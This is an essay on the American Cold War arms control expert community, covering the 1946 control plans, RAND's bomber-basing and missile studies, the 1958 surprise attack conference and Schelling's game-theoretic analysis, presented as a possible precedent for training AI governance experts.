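# The Cold War arms control expert community as a precedent for AI safety capacity

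## Nuclear weapons and arms control from 1945 to 1972

Arms control means limiting weapons and their use, by agreement or reciprocal restraint, to make war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. It took its modern form during the Cold War. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on any control of nuclear weapons, and each then built an arsenal that could destroy the other. By 1972 they had signed treaties on nuclear testing, the spread of nuclear weapons and missile defense. In the years between, a fairly small group of American strategists and scientists worked out what such treaties might be for, often well before either government was ready to sign one.

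Scholars disagree about whether the people who studied nuclear arms control before governments wanted it made the later agreements possible. If they did, that may be a reason to train experts in the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) before there is demand for them. The political scientist Emanuel Adler argued in *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) that an American expert community developed the ideas, that the US government adopted them as its basis for negotiation, and that they then spread to the Soviet Union. The historian Benjamin Wilson disputes the flattering version of this story in the Harvard Gazette interview *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were* (2025).

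People concerned with AI have drawn on both accounts. An Effective Altruism Forum post on *The emergence of cooperation* recommends Adler's history as evidence that communities of experts can influence powerful institutions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) also cites Adler, and calls for AI researchers to take a leading part in arms control research. *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026) uses Wilson's book to warn about experts who gained money and power by advising the government. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. A common objection to the comparison is that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy.

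### The plans of 1946

Scientists raised the question of how to control nuclear weapons before the war ended. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr made proposals in July 1944, and *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists six more plans between then and June 1946. In June 1945 a committee of physicists from the American bomb project, led by James Franck, warned that the United States could not keep its discoveries secret indefinitely and that an arms race would follow.

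The first detailed American plan for international control of atomic energy grew out of a meeting of foreign ministers in Moscow in December 1945. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviets accepted a United Nations commission on atomic energy but insisted that it answer on security matters to the Security Council, where they held a veto. Secretary of State James Byrnes then asked Under Secretary Dean Acheson to chair a policy committee, which recruited five consultants: David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three business executives. By mid-March, they had written the U.S. Department of State's *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

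Its central proposal, which came from Oppenheimer, was an international Atomic Development Authority that would hold a worldwide monopoly over most major atomic activities and own the materials and plants from which a country could make bombs. This changed the problem of verification, or checking that each party keeps an agreement. If only the authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, any national government running one would be in breach, and inspectors would not have to work out what the plant was for. The authority would also have to do its own research because, according to a Los Alamos National Laboratory account, the consultants thought that a body concerned only with enforcement would not know enough to recognize new threats.

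President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old who had advised presidents since the First World War, to present the plan. Baruch kept most of it but added penalties, which the report had deliberately left out so as not to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union. He wanted "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, with no veto in the Security Council. On June 14, 1946, he presented this version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would first ban the possession, production and use of nuclear weapons and only then discuss how to verify compliance. Neither side compromised. The Soviet Union abstained when the plan came to a vote on December 31, and by early 1947 it had failed.

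Accounts differ on who was to blame for the Baruch Plan's failure. The Department of Energy history stresses that Moscow never showed any intention of negotiating seriously, and cites a Soviet diplomat who privately told one of Baruch's aides that the Soviet Union wanted no outside interference. Hatz reports another explanation, that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like a way to make American nuclear dominance permanent. Both explanations can be true. The Soviet Union was rushing to build its own bomb, and the United States relied on its bomb to offset Soviet troops in Europe. Oppenheimer and the other consultants had produced a serious technical design within three months, and a better one probably would not have changed the result.

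### Deterrence and the fear of surprise attack

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years, until the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on August 29, 1949. Truman assured the public that the government had always allowed for this (Truman Library, 1949). But its intelligence analysts had not expected a test so soon, according to declassified records (National Security Archive); they did not yet know how far Soviet spies had penetrated the American project. Truman ordered a review of national security policy, and work sped up on the hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission explosion to set off nuclear fusion. The first American test of a hydrogen bomb, in November 1952, was several hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a comparable design in 1955.

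Nuclear weapons made deterrence the center of military thinking. Deterrence means persuading a possible attacker that it would lose more by attacking than it could gain. Wilson (2025) traces the noun to an English criminologist of the 1850s, who used it for the effect of punishment on criminals. The strategist Bernard Brodie applied the idea to nuclear weapons in 1946, writing that the military establishment's chief purpose "must be to avert" wars. Deterrence is hard to study because, as the historians Lawrence Freedman and Jeffrey Michaels write, it "succeeds when nothing happens" (quoted in Fujimoto and Benz), and there can be many reasons why no attack came.

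A threat to retaliate works only if the weapons survive long enough to carry it out. Strategists therefore distinguished a first strike, in which one side attacks before the other has used its nuclear weapons, from a second strike, in which a country retaliates after absorbing a nuclear attack. They called the ability to retaliate after such an attack second-strike capability. Albert Wohlstetter was a mathematician and logician at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force. He led two studies there, one on the vulnerability of American bombers and the other on the vulnerability of missiles.

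The danger was worst where an enemy practiced counterforce, the targeting of weapons and bases instead of cities. A force that can destroy the other side's missiles on the ground can also carry out a successful first strike, and the other side, knowing this, has a reason to launch early in a crisis. Counterforce can sound more humane than targeting cities, and William Borden, another early writer on the bomb, expected in 1946 that nuclear powers would spare each other's cities and attack each other's forces.

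On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. A rocket that could do this could also carry a warhead to another continent in about half an hour, while a bomber needed many hours. Shorter warning made mistakes more dangerous. Wilson told the Harvard Gazette that if a country's missiles are vulnerable and a blip on a radar screen looks like an attack, its leaders may feel that they have to fire before they know what the blip is. If the missiles are in hardened silos or in submarines that the enemy cannot find, the leaders can wait. When both sides can wait, neither gains by striking first or has a strong reason to expand its forces, a condition strategists call strategic stability. It rested on each country's ability to destroy the other even after being hit, which strategists by the 1960s called mutual assured destruction.

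### Why arms control was not disarmament

The new theory took shape in an argument over whether a country could make itself safe by its own choices. The futurist Herman Kahn thought the United States could reduce nuclear risk as far as possible by getting its own offensive and defensive forces right. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), a University of Maryland paper, recounts how some fellow strategists replied that steps that look rational to a country protecting itself can give its opponent new reasons to build more weapons or to shoot first. The best American force therefore depended on how Moscow would respond to it. In 1961 Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin built what became the classical case for arms control on this idea. They argued that both superpowers would lose from a war neither wanted, so even enemies had something to bargain over.

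Disarmament treats the reduction or abolition of weapons as a goal in itself, and in practice it could conflict with arms control. An arms controller might welcome a new fleet of missile submarines because submarines are hard to destroy in a first strike, while a supporter of disarmament would object to the additional missiles. The arms controllers argued that no one could verify complete disarmament and that it would be unstable, since the first country to rearm would have a great advantage. Wilson remarks in the Harvard Gazette that this argument was also convenient for the weapons research organizations that many of them represented. Those ties don't make the argument wrong, but they are a reason to consider the interests of the people making it.

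### From the Cuban missile crisis to SALT

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles after thirteen days in which both governments prepared for war. The three main arms control agreements of the period followed over the next ten years.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on August 5, 1963. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. According to DocsTeach's *Test Ban Treaty*, it allowed underground explosions as long as no radioactive debris spread beyond the testing country's territory. This exception made agreement possible because it removed the need for on-site inspections, which, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*,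 worried the Kremlin.

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT) opened for signature on July 1, 1968. In the text published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), countries with nuclear weapons promise not to pass them on, countries without them promise not to acquire them and to accept international inspection of their nuclear materials, and all promise to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. The superpowers had not opened their own arsenals to inspection.

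On the day of the signing, President Lyndon Johnson announced that the United States and the Soviet Union would negotiate limits on their long-range weapons, but the talks did not begin until November 17, 1969, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, produced two agreements in May 1972, known together as SALT I. One was the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. An ABM system shoots down incoming missile warheads, and the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, lists its parts as interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. The treaty limited each country to two defended areas with no more than 100 interceptors in each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one area.

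A ban on defending one's own cities can, counterintuitively, discourage both a first strike and a missile buildup. A country that attacked first and destroyed most of its enemy's missiles would face retaliation from only the few that survived. A defense far too thin to stop a full attack might stop those few, and a leader who believed this would have more reason to strike first. The enemy would build more missiles to be sure of getting some through.

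The other agreement in SALT I, the Interim Agreement, froze the number of long-range missile launchers on each side for five years. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the land-based totals as 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. The agreement did not cover bombers or limit warheads, so it allowed MIRVs. A MIRV, or multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle, is one of several warheads on a single missile, each of which can hit a different target. If two countries each have 1,000 single-warhead missiles, an attacker must use at least one missile for each one it hopes to destroy, so it gains nothing by the exchange. With three warheads on each missile, the attacker can target all 1,000 enemy missiles with 334 of its own and keep the rest. MIRVs thus restored the incentive to strike first that the ABM Treaty was meant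 to reduce.

Both SALT agreements relied on what the ABM Treaty calls "national technical means of verification", chiefly spy satellites and other equipment that each country operated for itself. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's. The negotiators of 1972 limited things that a satellite could count, and did not adopt the 1946 consultants' proposal for an international body to own the dangerous plants. The arrangement lasted three decades, until the United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002.

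### Who the experts were

Adler calls the people behind these ideas an epistemic community. Haas (1992), introducing the journal issue that included Adler's article, defines the term as a network of professionals with recognized expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence and a policy project. The arms controllers' shared value was avoiding nuclear war, and their central causal belief was that vulnerable weapons invite attack. They trusted physics and formal models, and they wanted governments to adopt limits that would make both sides' forces more stable.

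Haas also describes how such a group gains influence. When officials cannot estimate the consequences of a problem, they turn to specialists, who tell them how the problem works and sometimes where the national interest lies. If the specialists then obtain posts in government, their way of seeing the problem can outlast the occasion that brought them in. Haas adds that the distribution of power between states still limits what such a group can achieve.

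The arms control community formed toward the end of the 1950s, when, in the description of the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, American physicists and social scientists created the field together. Adler treats it as a collection of factions that agreed on enough to stand together against their rivals. Four groups matter most:

- RAND analysts such as Wohlstetter studied nuclear war with the tools of mathematics and economics, largely under Air Force contracts.
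- University scholars turned this work into a general theory; The Harvard Crimson names Schelling and Halperin as the main arms control specialists at Harvard's Center for International Affairs in the early 1960s.
- Scientists with security clearances, many of them veterans of the wartime laboratories, advised the government on secret technical questions, notably through the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), which served presidents from 1957 to 1973.
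- Participants in the Pugwash conferences, unofficial meetings of scientists that began in 1957, discussed nuclear weapons with colleagues from the other side of the Cold War.

The same person could belong to several of these groups. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer, was staff director of a 1957 government study of civil defense and nuclear vulnerability. He finished it convinced that no defense could protect the American people in a global nuclear war, and took up disarmament questions as a member of PSAC. The physicist Leo Szilard is harder to classify. He stayed outside both RAND and the government, but he anticipated the nuclear stalemate about a decade before arms control became prominent, and he influenced people who had access to officials.

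The arms control community did not include campaigners for nuclear abolition or world government, who had different goals. One of their organizations, the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, did sometimes help the arms controllers. Soviet scientists took part in discussions at Pugwash but were not part of the community Adler describes, which is American. Haas's definition does not require members to be independent, so the community included the scientists who, in Wilson's account, represented weapons contractors and other parts of the military establishment.

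## How RAND trained nuclear strategists, 1946–1960

Most of RAND's nuclear strategists knew little about military strategy when they arrived. James Digby, who worked there for 40 years, recalls in RAND's *Project AIR FORCE* (1996) that one colleague had the library order the works of Sun Tzu. Another organized games of Kriegspiel, a form of chess in which players cannot see each other's pieces. History was of limited help with nuclear weapons, so they learned the subject by working on problems that the Air Force had to solve. RAND gave them access to secret data and colleagues from other disciplines, and a team could spend years on a good idea.

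### Organization and funding

RAND grew out of a worry that scientists would lose interest in military work once the Second World War ended. In November 1944 General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, asked the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán how the service could keep their help. The result was Project RAND, short for "research and development". INFORMS's *RAND Corporation* dates the project to a contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company in December 1945. Its first report, in May 1946, was about designing an artificial satellite. General Curtis LeMay had allowed three weeks for the work because he knew the Navy was preparing its own satellite study.

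The contract left RAND's subject almost entirely open, calling for continuing research on "the broad subject of air warfare" to recommend "preferred" methods to the Air Force. In a talk around 1955, a RAND speaker explained that the staff understood "preferred" as an economist would, to mean the method that does a given job at the lowest cost or gets the most capability out of a given budget. This reading gave economists a central place in what might otherwise have been an engineering organization.

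RAND had about 200 researchers by 1948, when it left Douglas and became an independent nonprofit corporation. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Helps Privatize RAND*, the Ford Foundation supplied an interest-free loan and guaranteed a bank loan, which gave RAND $1 million in operating capital. Ford expanded its loan in 1952 so that RAND could diversify its research. RAND also worked for the Atomic Energy Commission, but the Air Force remained its main client for many years.

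By the mid-1950s RAND had seven technical divisions, ranging from nuclear physics and missiles to economics and social science. More than half of the professional staff had graduate degrees, and more than a quarter had doctorates. For a large study, managers drew specialists from several divisions into one team, which handed detailed questions back to the divisions. An economist who needed to know how a hangar would stand up to a nuclear blast could ask someone who worked on blast effects.

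Colleagues were also the first critics. Carl Builder, a RAND defense analyst, writes in the 1996 collection that RAND's own specialists often attacked people with new ideas, who then had to get past a nervous management before they faced the Air Force. Acknowledgments in RAND papers suggest how many colleagues could take part in this criticism. In *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) thank more than 30 staff members for criticism and advice, among them Bernard Brodie, William Kaufmann and Thomas Schelling.

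Much of the work was secret, but the Air Force encouraged RAND to publish what it could. By the 1955 talk, RAND had published 16 books and placed reports in 40 libraries around the country, and it was issuing about 100 unclassified papers a year. Scholars without security clearances could therefore follow at least part of the discussion.

### Systems analysis

RAND's best-known method was systems analysis, which compares whole ways of doing a job, including their costs, their supporting equipment and the enemy's likely responses. It grew out of operations research, which scientists had used during the Second World War to study narrower military problems, such as how a squadron should fly to lose fewer bombers. A systems analyst might ask whether the next billion dollars should go to bombers, tankers to refuel them or radar to warn them of an attack.

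The 1955 speaker justified the method by arguing that a choice between weapon systems depends on engineering, supply, economics and politics. Nobody is an expert in all of these, he said, so nobody's intuition about the whole deserves much trust. Ed Paxson led RAND's first big systems analysis, which studied an air campaign against the Soviet Union. The next studied the defense of the United States against air attack. Ed Barlow drew a flow chart of the problem and appointed experts to analyze each box.

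Albert Wohlstetter added some rules of his own, which are described in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009), a collection of his and his wife Roberta's writings. He thought analysts should question the goals they were given, since a goal may conflict with other goals or cost more than it is worth. He wanted them to design new options as well as compare existing ones. Where the facts were uncertain, he recommended making assumptions that favored the existing plan, so that if it still did much worse than the alternatives, its defenders could not blame the assumptions.

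### The bomber-basing study

In May 1951 Charles Hitch, the head of RAND's economics division, offered Wohlstetter a question from the Air Force about how the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which operated the long-range bombers, should base itself overseas. Wohlstetter, then 37, had studied mathematical logic, managed quality control in a wartime factory and worked for a company that tried to mass-produce houses. He first thought the question was a routine logistics problem, but he changed his mind after considering it over a weekend and began a study with the economists Fred Hoffman and Henry Rowen and the aeronautical engineer Robert Lutz. Large sums depended on the answer, since Congress had already appropriated $3.5 billion for bases at home and abroad in the 1952 fiscal year alone.

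*Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (R-266), the final report by Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954), started from the Air Force's plan for 1956. In peacetime, most of the bombers would stay at about 30 bases in the United States. When war broke out, nearly all the combat-ready medium bombers would fly to about 70 bases overseas and attack from there. Most of the force would be B-47s, which could reach a target about 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refueling, but even the closest bases in the United States were about 3,300 nautical miles from the main Soviet industrial targets.

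Air Force planners assumed that they would have enough warning of a Soviet attack to launch their own bombers first. On that assumption, the best base was the one from which bombers could attack most effectively. Wohlstetter's team instead analyzed campaigns in which the Soviet Union bombed the bases, and asked which system of bases would leave the United States with the most striking power afterward for a given budget.

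The team compared bases by their distances to the targets, to good places for entering Soviet air defenses, to sources of supply and to the airfields from which Soviet bombers could strike. A base near the Soviet border saved fuel on the way to the target, but Soviet bombers also needed less fuel to reach it. The team considered four ways of handling this trade-off.

| Where the bombers would operate | How they would reach targets | Result |
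|---|---|---|
| Overseas, close to the Soviet Union | Short flights | Cost rises steeply as the Soviet Union uses more bombs |
| Overseas, farther back | Longer flights, with more refueling | Worst of the four: still exposed, and expensive to refuel |
| United States | Refueling in the air | Less exposed, but very expensive |
| United States | Brief refueling stops at overseas bases | Cheapest, and least sensitive to the size of a Soviet attack |

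Refueling in the air was expensive because each additional tanker extended a bomber's range by less than the one before. Reaching a radius of 3,600 nautical miles this way cost three times as much as operating a B-47 without refueling, and reaching 5,200 cost ten times as much. A refueling base on the ground added only about 15 percent to the three-year cost of a group of bombers, before allowing for defenses and damage. In one comparison, a campaign to destroy 80 percent of a set of Soviet industrial targets cost 3.2 times as much with air refueling as with ground refueling. Ground refueling also let bombers approach from the south in darkness, so Soviet commanders could not mass their fighters in the north.

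Vulnerability was a bigger problem than cost. The team estimated that a single surprise attack using 120 atomic bombs could destroy or disable 75 to 85 percent of the medium bombers at their US bases. With enough warning to fly the aircraft away, losses would fall below 20 percent. Overseas there would rarely be enough warning, partly because five-sixths of the planned bases were within 100 miles of the sea, where radar coverage was poor. A fairly small number of bombs there could then destroy most of the bombers that had survived the attack on the United States.

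Better defenses helped overseas bases up to a point. A package of radar, interceptors and blast protection raised the cost of each bomber bought by 30 percent but cut the cost of each surviving bomber by 35 percent, which implies that it doubled the share that survived. But if the Air Force spread its bombers over twice as many bases or built stronger shelters, the Soviet Union could respond with twice as many bombs or bigger ones. The team concluded that the most reliable protection was to have the bombers elsewhere when the bombs fell, since an additional Soviet bomb would then gain very little.

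They therefore recommended keeping the bombers in the United States, evacuating them on warning and using overseas bases mainly for refueling. Each bomber would stop for two or three hours at a refueling base near the Soviet Union, on an irregular schedule. The Air Force could add decoys and mock landings so that Soviet planners would not know which bases were occupied. Wohlstetter still called overseas bases "indispensable" in *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

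The serious argument for keeping bombers overseas was that they could strike more often. *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location* (Wohlstetter and Rowen, 1952) considered an estimate that an overseas force might carry out more than two and a half times as many strikes in a given period as a force based at home. The Air Force gave this a lot of weight. The 1954 report replied that even if each overseas bomber flew twice as often, the same money would destroy targets faster from home, because the overseas budget also had to cover supplies, defenses and bombers that never took off.

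The team acknowledged that they had no reliable knowledge of what the Soviet Union would be able to do in 1956. They tried both light and heavy Soviet attacks, but most of their simulated campaigns sent only the bombers already planned against one set of industrial targets. They conceded that overseas bases would look better if the goal were to slow an advancing army, or if the Soviet nuclear force were much smaller than expected.

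The team needed several months of briefings to persuade the Air Force, because many officers resisted the findings at first. According to Zarate and Sokolski, the Air Force accepted the main conclusion by late 1953 and began planning to move SAC's main operating bases to the United States, so the final report calls the old plan the "formerly programmed" system. Digby remembers that the Air Force resisted the team's advice and followed it only around 1960, when it put missiles in underground silos. These accounts may refer to different recommendations, since changing where bombers would operate was easier than rebuilding their bases. The 1954 report links the changes in Air Force planning to the growing Soviet stockpile, so RAND probably sped up a change that also had other causes.

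### From bombers to missiles

Before the basing report was finished, two members of the team, Wohlstetter and Hoffman, had concluded that its solution would not last. In *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (1954), they pointed out that long-range missiles would leave bombers no time to escape, so every measure designed to protect them in the 1950s would fail.

Wohlstetter, Hoffman and Rowen took up this problem in a second study, completed in September 1956. They treated deterrence as a subject in itself more than they had in the basing study. Ten years earlier, Brodie had assumed that cities would be the natural targets for nuclear weapons. The new study examined a smaller, quieter attack on the American nuclear force, meant to prevent retaliation. Zarate and Sokolski credit the team with coining the terms "first strike" and "second strike" to distinguish striking first from retaliating.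 The team considered matching the Soviet Union plane for plane irrelevant to deterrence.

The study made more than 50 recommendations. Under one, called Fail-Safe, bombers would take off on an uncertain warning, fly to a set point and return home unless explicitly ordered to continue. Commanders could then protect the bombers without deciding immediately whether the warning was real. Another was to put missiles underground. Engineers had believed that a structure could withstand a blast pressure of at most 30 or 40 pounds per square inch, but Paul Weidlinger, an engineer working with the team, designed a silo to withstand 200.

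Wohlstetter brought the argument to the public in "The Delicate Balance of Terror", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1959. Many Western writers believed that owning nuclear weapons was enough to deter an attack. He replied that a government would weigh the risks of striking first against the risks of not striking, and that in a bad enough crisis not striking could look worse. Japan had reasoned this way before Pearl Harbor. The British physicist P. M. S. Blackett objected that Wohlstetter could not have thought very deeply about the consequences of nuclear war if he considered such a decision sane. Neither the cost tables nor the blast calculations could settle their disagreement about how leaders behave when every choice is terrible. Wohlstetter's practical advice to hide or harden weapons holds up better than his account of how leaders think, because the advice is useful under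 either view.

### Accidental explosions and locks

A force that is ready to retaliate quickly may also be easier to set off by mistake. According to a first-person account in Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion*, apparently by the RAND political scientist Fred Iklé, American nuclear weapons had no safety locks until 1957, and a single airman with access to a weapon might have been able to detonate it.

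Iklé studied how a nuclear weapon might be detonated by accident or without authorization, working with a psychiatrist, Gerald Aronson, and a statistician, Albert Madansky. A psychiatrist was unusual on a weapons study, but one of the dangers was a disturbed person acting alone. *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé 1958) proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves and making wider use of sensors that would prevent a warhead from firing outside an authorized use.

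The idea spread quickly within RAND. Seven months later Wohlstetter and Rowen, in *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, suggested locks that would open only with coded combinations from responsible military commands. They wanted to scatter weapons more widely so that an attacker could not destroy them all, which made central control of each weapon more important. *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental* dates the fitting of such locks, called permissive action links, to 1962.

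Zarate and Sokolski credit Iklé and his two colleagues with developing the concept. Engineers at Sandia, a weapons laboratory, were working on nuclear safety in the same years, so the RAND memorandum was probably one influence among several. Still, the locks came only about four years after the memorandum. The United States could install them without Soviet agreement, and the Air Force did not have to give up any weapons.

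### Five careers

Brodie was already known for his 1946 writing on deterrence when he came to RAND. He completed the book on nuclear strategy he had been planning, *Strategy in the Missile Age*, while he was there, and Digby calls it the first of its kind. Wohlstetter, by contrast, became a strategist at RAND, and he never held a government post in the field.

The success of the basing work made it easier for RAND to promote other studies of nuclear war. Herman Kahn led one on civil defense and later wrote *On Thermonuclear War*. Kaufmann contributed to a study of the Air Force's offensive forces, and in 1959 and 1960 he turned his part into a briefing that argued strongly for counterforce. Kaufmann joined the Pentagon as a consultant in 1961 (Li 2016), and several other RAND analysts went to Washington at about the same time.

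Schelling had been a government economist and then served on RAND's senior staff before he went to Harvard. His time at RAND is easy to see in his writing. *Meteors, Mischief, and War* argues for a nuclear force that can survive an attack, and warns of wars that begin with a false alarm or a third party's mischief. Wohlstetter's group had spent much of the 1950s on the same dangers.

These five men left RAND without a shared doctrine. Kaufmann's case for counterforce conflicted with the strategic stability that Schelling came to favor. But they shared a habit of asking what an opponent would do next, and they had enough technical knowledge to argue with generals about the answer. RAND could also bring people back after government service. Rowen, who had worked on the basing study at the start of the 1950s, returned to head RAND after more than five years in Washington, as Time's *Defense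 Top Hand at Rand* reports.

### The influence of the Air Force

RAND had more freedom than its dependence on one client would suggest. Its founders had agreed that it should choose its own research topics as far as possible. It could also turn down work. Its president, Frank Collbohm, refused an offer to run systems engineering for the intercontinental missile program because he thought the work would change RAND too much.

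The Air Force still influenced RAND's agenda. RAND studied strategic bombing first, partly because many of its early staff came from the aircraft industry and partly because bombing was the Air Force's most important problem. When the Air Force asked for research on logistics, RAND suggested that another organization do it, then agreed to do it. In the mid-1950s the Air Staff listed long-range problems suitable for RAND and found that RAND was already studying or had scheduled most of them. The 1955 speaker presented this as proof that RAND understood the Air Force's needs, but it could equally mean that RAND's researchers had learned to see problems as the Air Force did.

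Officials delayed unwelcome findings more often than they suppressed them outright. In the late 1950s, when official thinking was concerned almost entirely with all-out war, Fritz Sallagar led a study of limited nuclear war that used an imaginary conflict in Iran. The Air Staff held back the reports but eventually released them. Another team, which had criticized NATO's strategy for defending Europe, waited in Paris for a week before the alliance's supreme commander reluctantly agreed to hear its results.

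These stories come mostly from RAND's own anniversary volume, whose contributors had reason to be proud of their independence. The Air Force's influence shows more clearly in what the studies took for granted. Wohlstetter's team told SAC that its plan would leave most of its bombers destroyed, but the solution it proposed was a safer and more effective bomber force. The four options in the basing study did not include an agreement with the Soviet Union to limit bombers, and nobody had asked for one. Some of RAND's leading figures later contributed to the Geneva Surprise Attack Conference in the late 1950s, where American and Soviet delegates discussed the danger of surprise attack, which the basing study had treated as a problem for the Air Force to solve alone.

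## How strategists and universities worked out a theory of arms control, 1958–1961

In November 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc experts met in Geneva to discuss how to prevent a surprise attack. They could not agree on what the subject included, and the talks broke up after about five weeks. Some of the Americans learned from this failure that inspection alone could make their country less safe. The conference also raised the odd possibility that the United States would gain from making Soviet missiles harder to destroy. Over the next three years, a group of economists, lawyers and scientists, centered on Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), built a theory of arms control around that possibility.

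### The surprise attack conference

On July 21, 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that each superpower let the other photograph its territory from the air, so that both could see that no attack was coming. The Soviet Union rejected this plan, known as Open Skies, two weeks later (CNA, *Working with the Adversary*, 2023). On July 2, 1958, the Soviets proposed a conference of experts on surprise attack. In *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Killian*, the secretary of state asked Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, to study what the United States could gain from inspection.

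American officials disagreed about whether the conference should discuss limits on weapons. According to the *Memorandum From Minshull to Killian*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to leave limits out because they considered these part of disarmament, while the State Department thought the talks would achieve little without them. Killian expected the subject to come up regardless, and in his *Letter From Killian to John Foster Dulles* he warned that discussions with the Soviets would not stay technical for long.

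When the conference opened on November 10, the chief American delegate, William Foster, kept to technical questions and did not mention disarmament. The Soviets complained about this in broadcasts collected by the CIA (1958), and about his wish to speak of "reducing" the danger of surprise attack instead of "preventing" it. The Soviet delegates refused to consider inspection without limits on weapons. The talks ended on December 18 without an agreement, and the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III* dates their formal suspension to January 21, 1959.

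The chemist George Kistiakowsky, one of the American delegates, lost faith in the American position while he was helping to present it. Inspectors would learn where each side kept its bombers and missiles, how ready they were and how well protected. If the inspectors then failed to warn of an attack, their findings would have helped the attacker choose its targets. With missiles, this risk was not worth taking, because even a perfect inspector could give only a few minutes' notice, and nobody knew how to monitor submarines. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, Kistiakowsky told the president that inspection made sense only together with limits on weapons. With such limits, a country would have plenty of time to notice that its rival was keeping too many missiles, and would not depend on split-second warning.

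Kistiakowsky also thought the Soviets had prepared better. He said they had kept a strong group at work on disarmament since the Second World War and saw the weak points in American proposals at once. The President's Science Advisory Committee drew the same lesson in a memo that Killian forwarded to Dulles's successor, Christian Herter. In the memo, attached to the *Letter From Killian to Herter*, the committee argued that assembling a new study group for each conference put the United States at a disadvantage. It proposed a permanent director and staff, research contracts with organizations such as RAND and Harvard's Russian Research Center, and conferences that might last a whole summer. It also listed problems to study, including how an inspection scheme could protect each side's retaliatory forces even when it failed to give warning.

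### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Thomas Schelling treated surprise attack as a problem in logic and asked whether two rational governments could reason their way into a war that neither wanted. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a 1958 RAND paper that became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he imagined going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting a burglar who also has one. Neither man wants to shoot, but each may do so because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other thinks that he is about to, and so on.

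He first considered giving each layer of suspicion its own probability. P₁ would be the chance that the other side simply prefers to attack, P₂ the chance that it thinks you prefer to attack, P₃ the chance that it thinks you think it does, and so on. The overall chance of an attack would then be 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃)…, which grows with every layer. He dropped this formula because each probability was a separate guess, with nothing in the model to derive it from.

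He then treated the problem as a game in which each side chooses whether to attack. The table gives one side's payoffs, and the other side's are the same with the roles reversed.

| Your choice | The other side waits | The other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | −0.5 |
| Attack | 0.5 | 0 |

Peace is the best outcome for both sides, so if each were sure the other would not attack, both would wait. Schelling added a known chance, P, that a side attacks when it should not, because of madness, a mistake or a real preference for war. Suppose peace is worth 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and both sides attacking at once 0. If P is 0.2 for the other side, waiting is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7 on average and attacking is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so waiting is better. If P is 0.8, waiting is worth −0.2 and attacking 0.1, so attacking is better. The two are equal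 at P = 0.5. In general, if a successful surprise attack is worth h and suffering one is worth −h, waiting is better as long as P is less than 1 − h.

In this game, whether the sides attack depends on whether P is above the threshold for at least one of them, so fear does not build up gradually as it seemed to with the burglar. If P is below the threshold for both sides, neither has a reason to attack, each knows this about the other, and further layers of suspicion don't change that. If P is above the threshold for even one side, the other will strike in self-defense. The first side expects this, so both attack.

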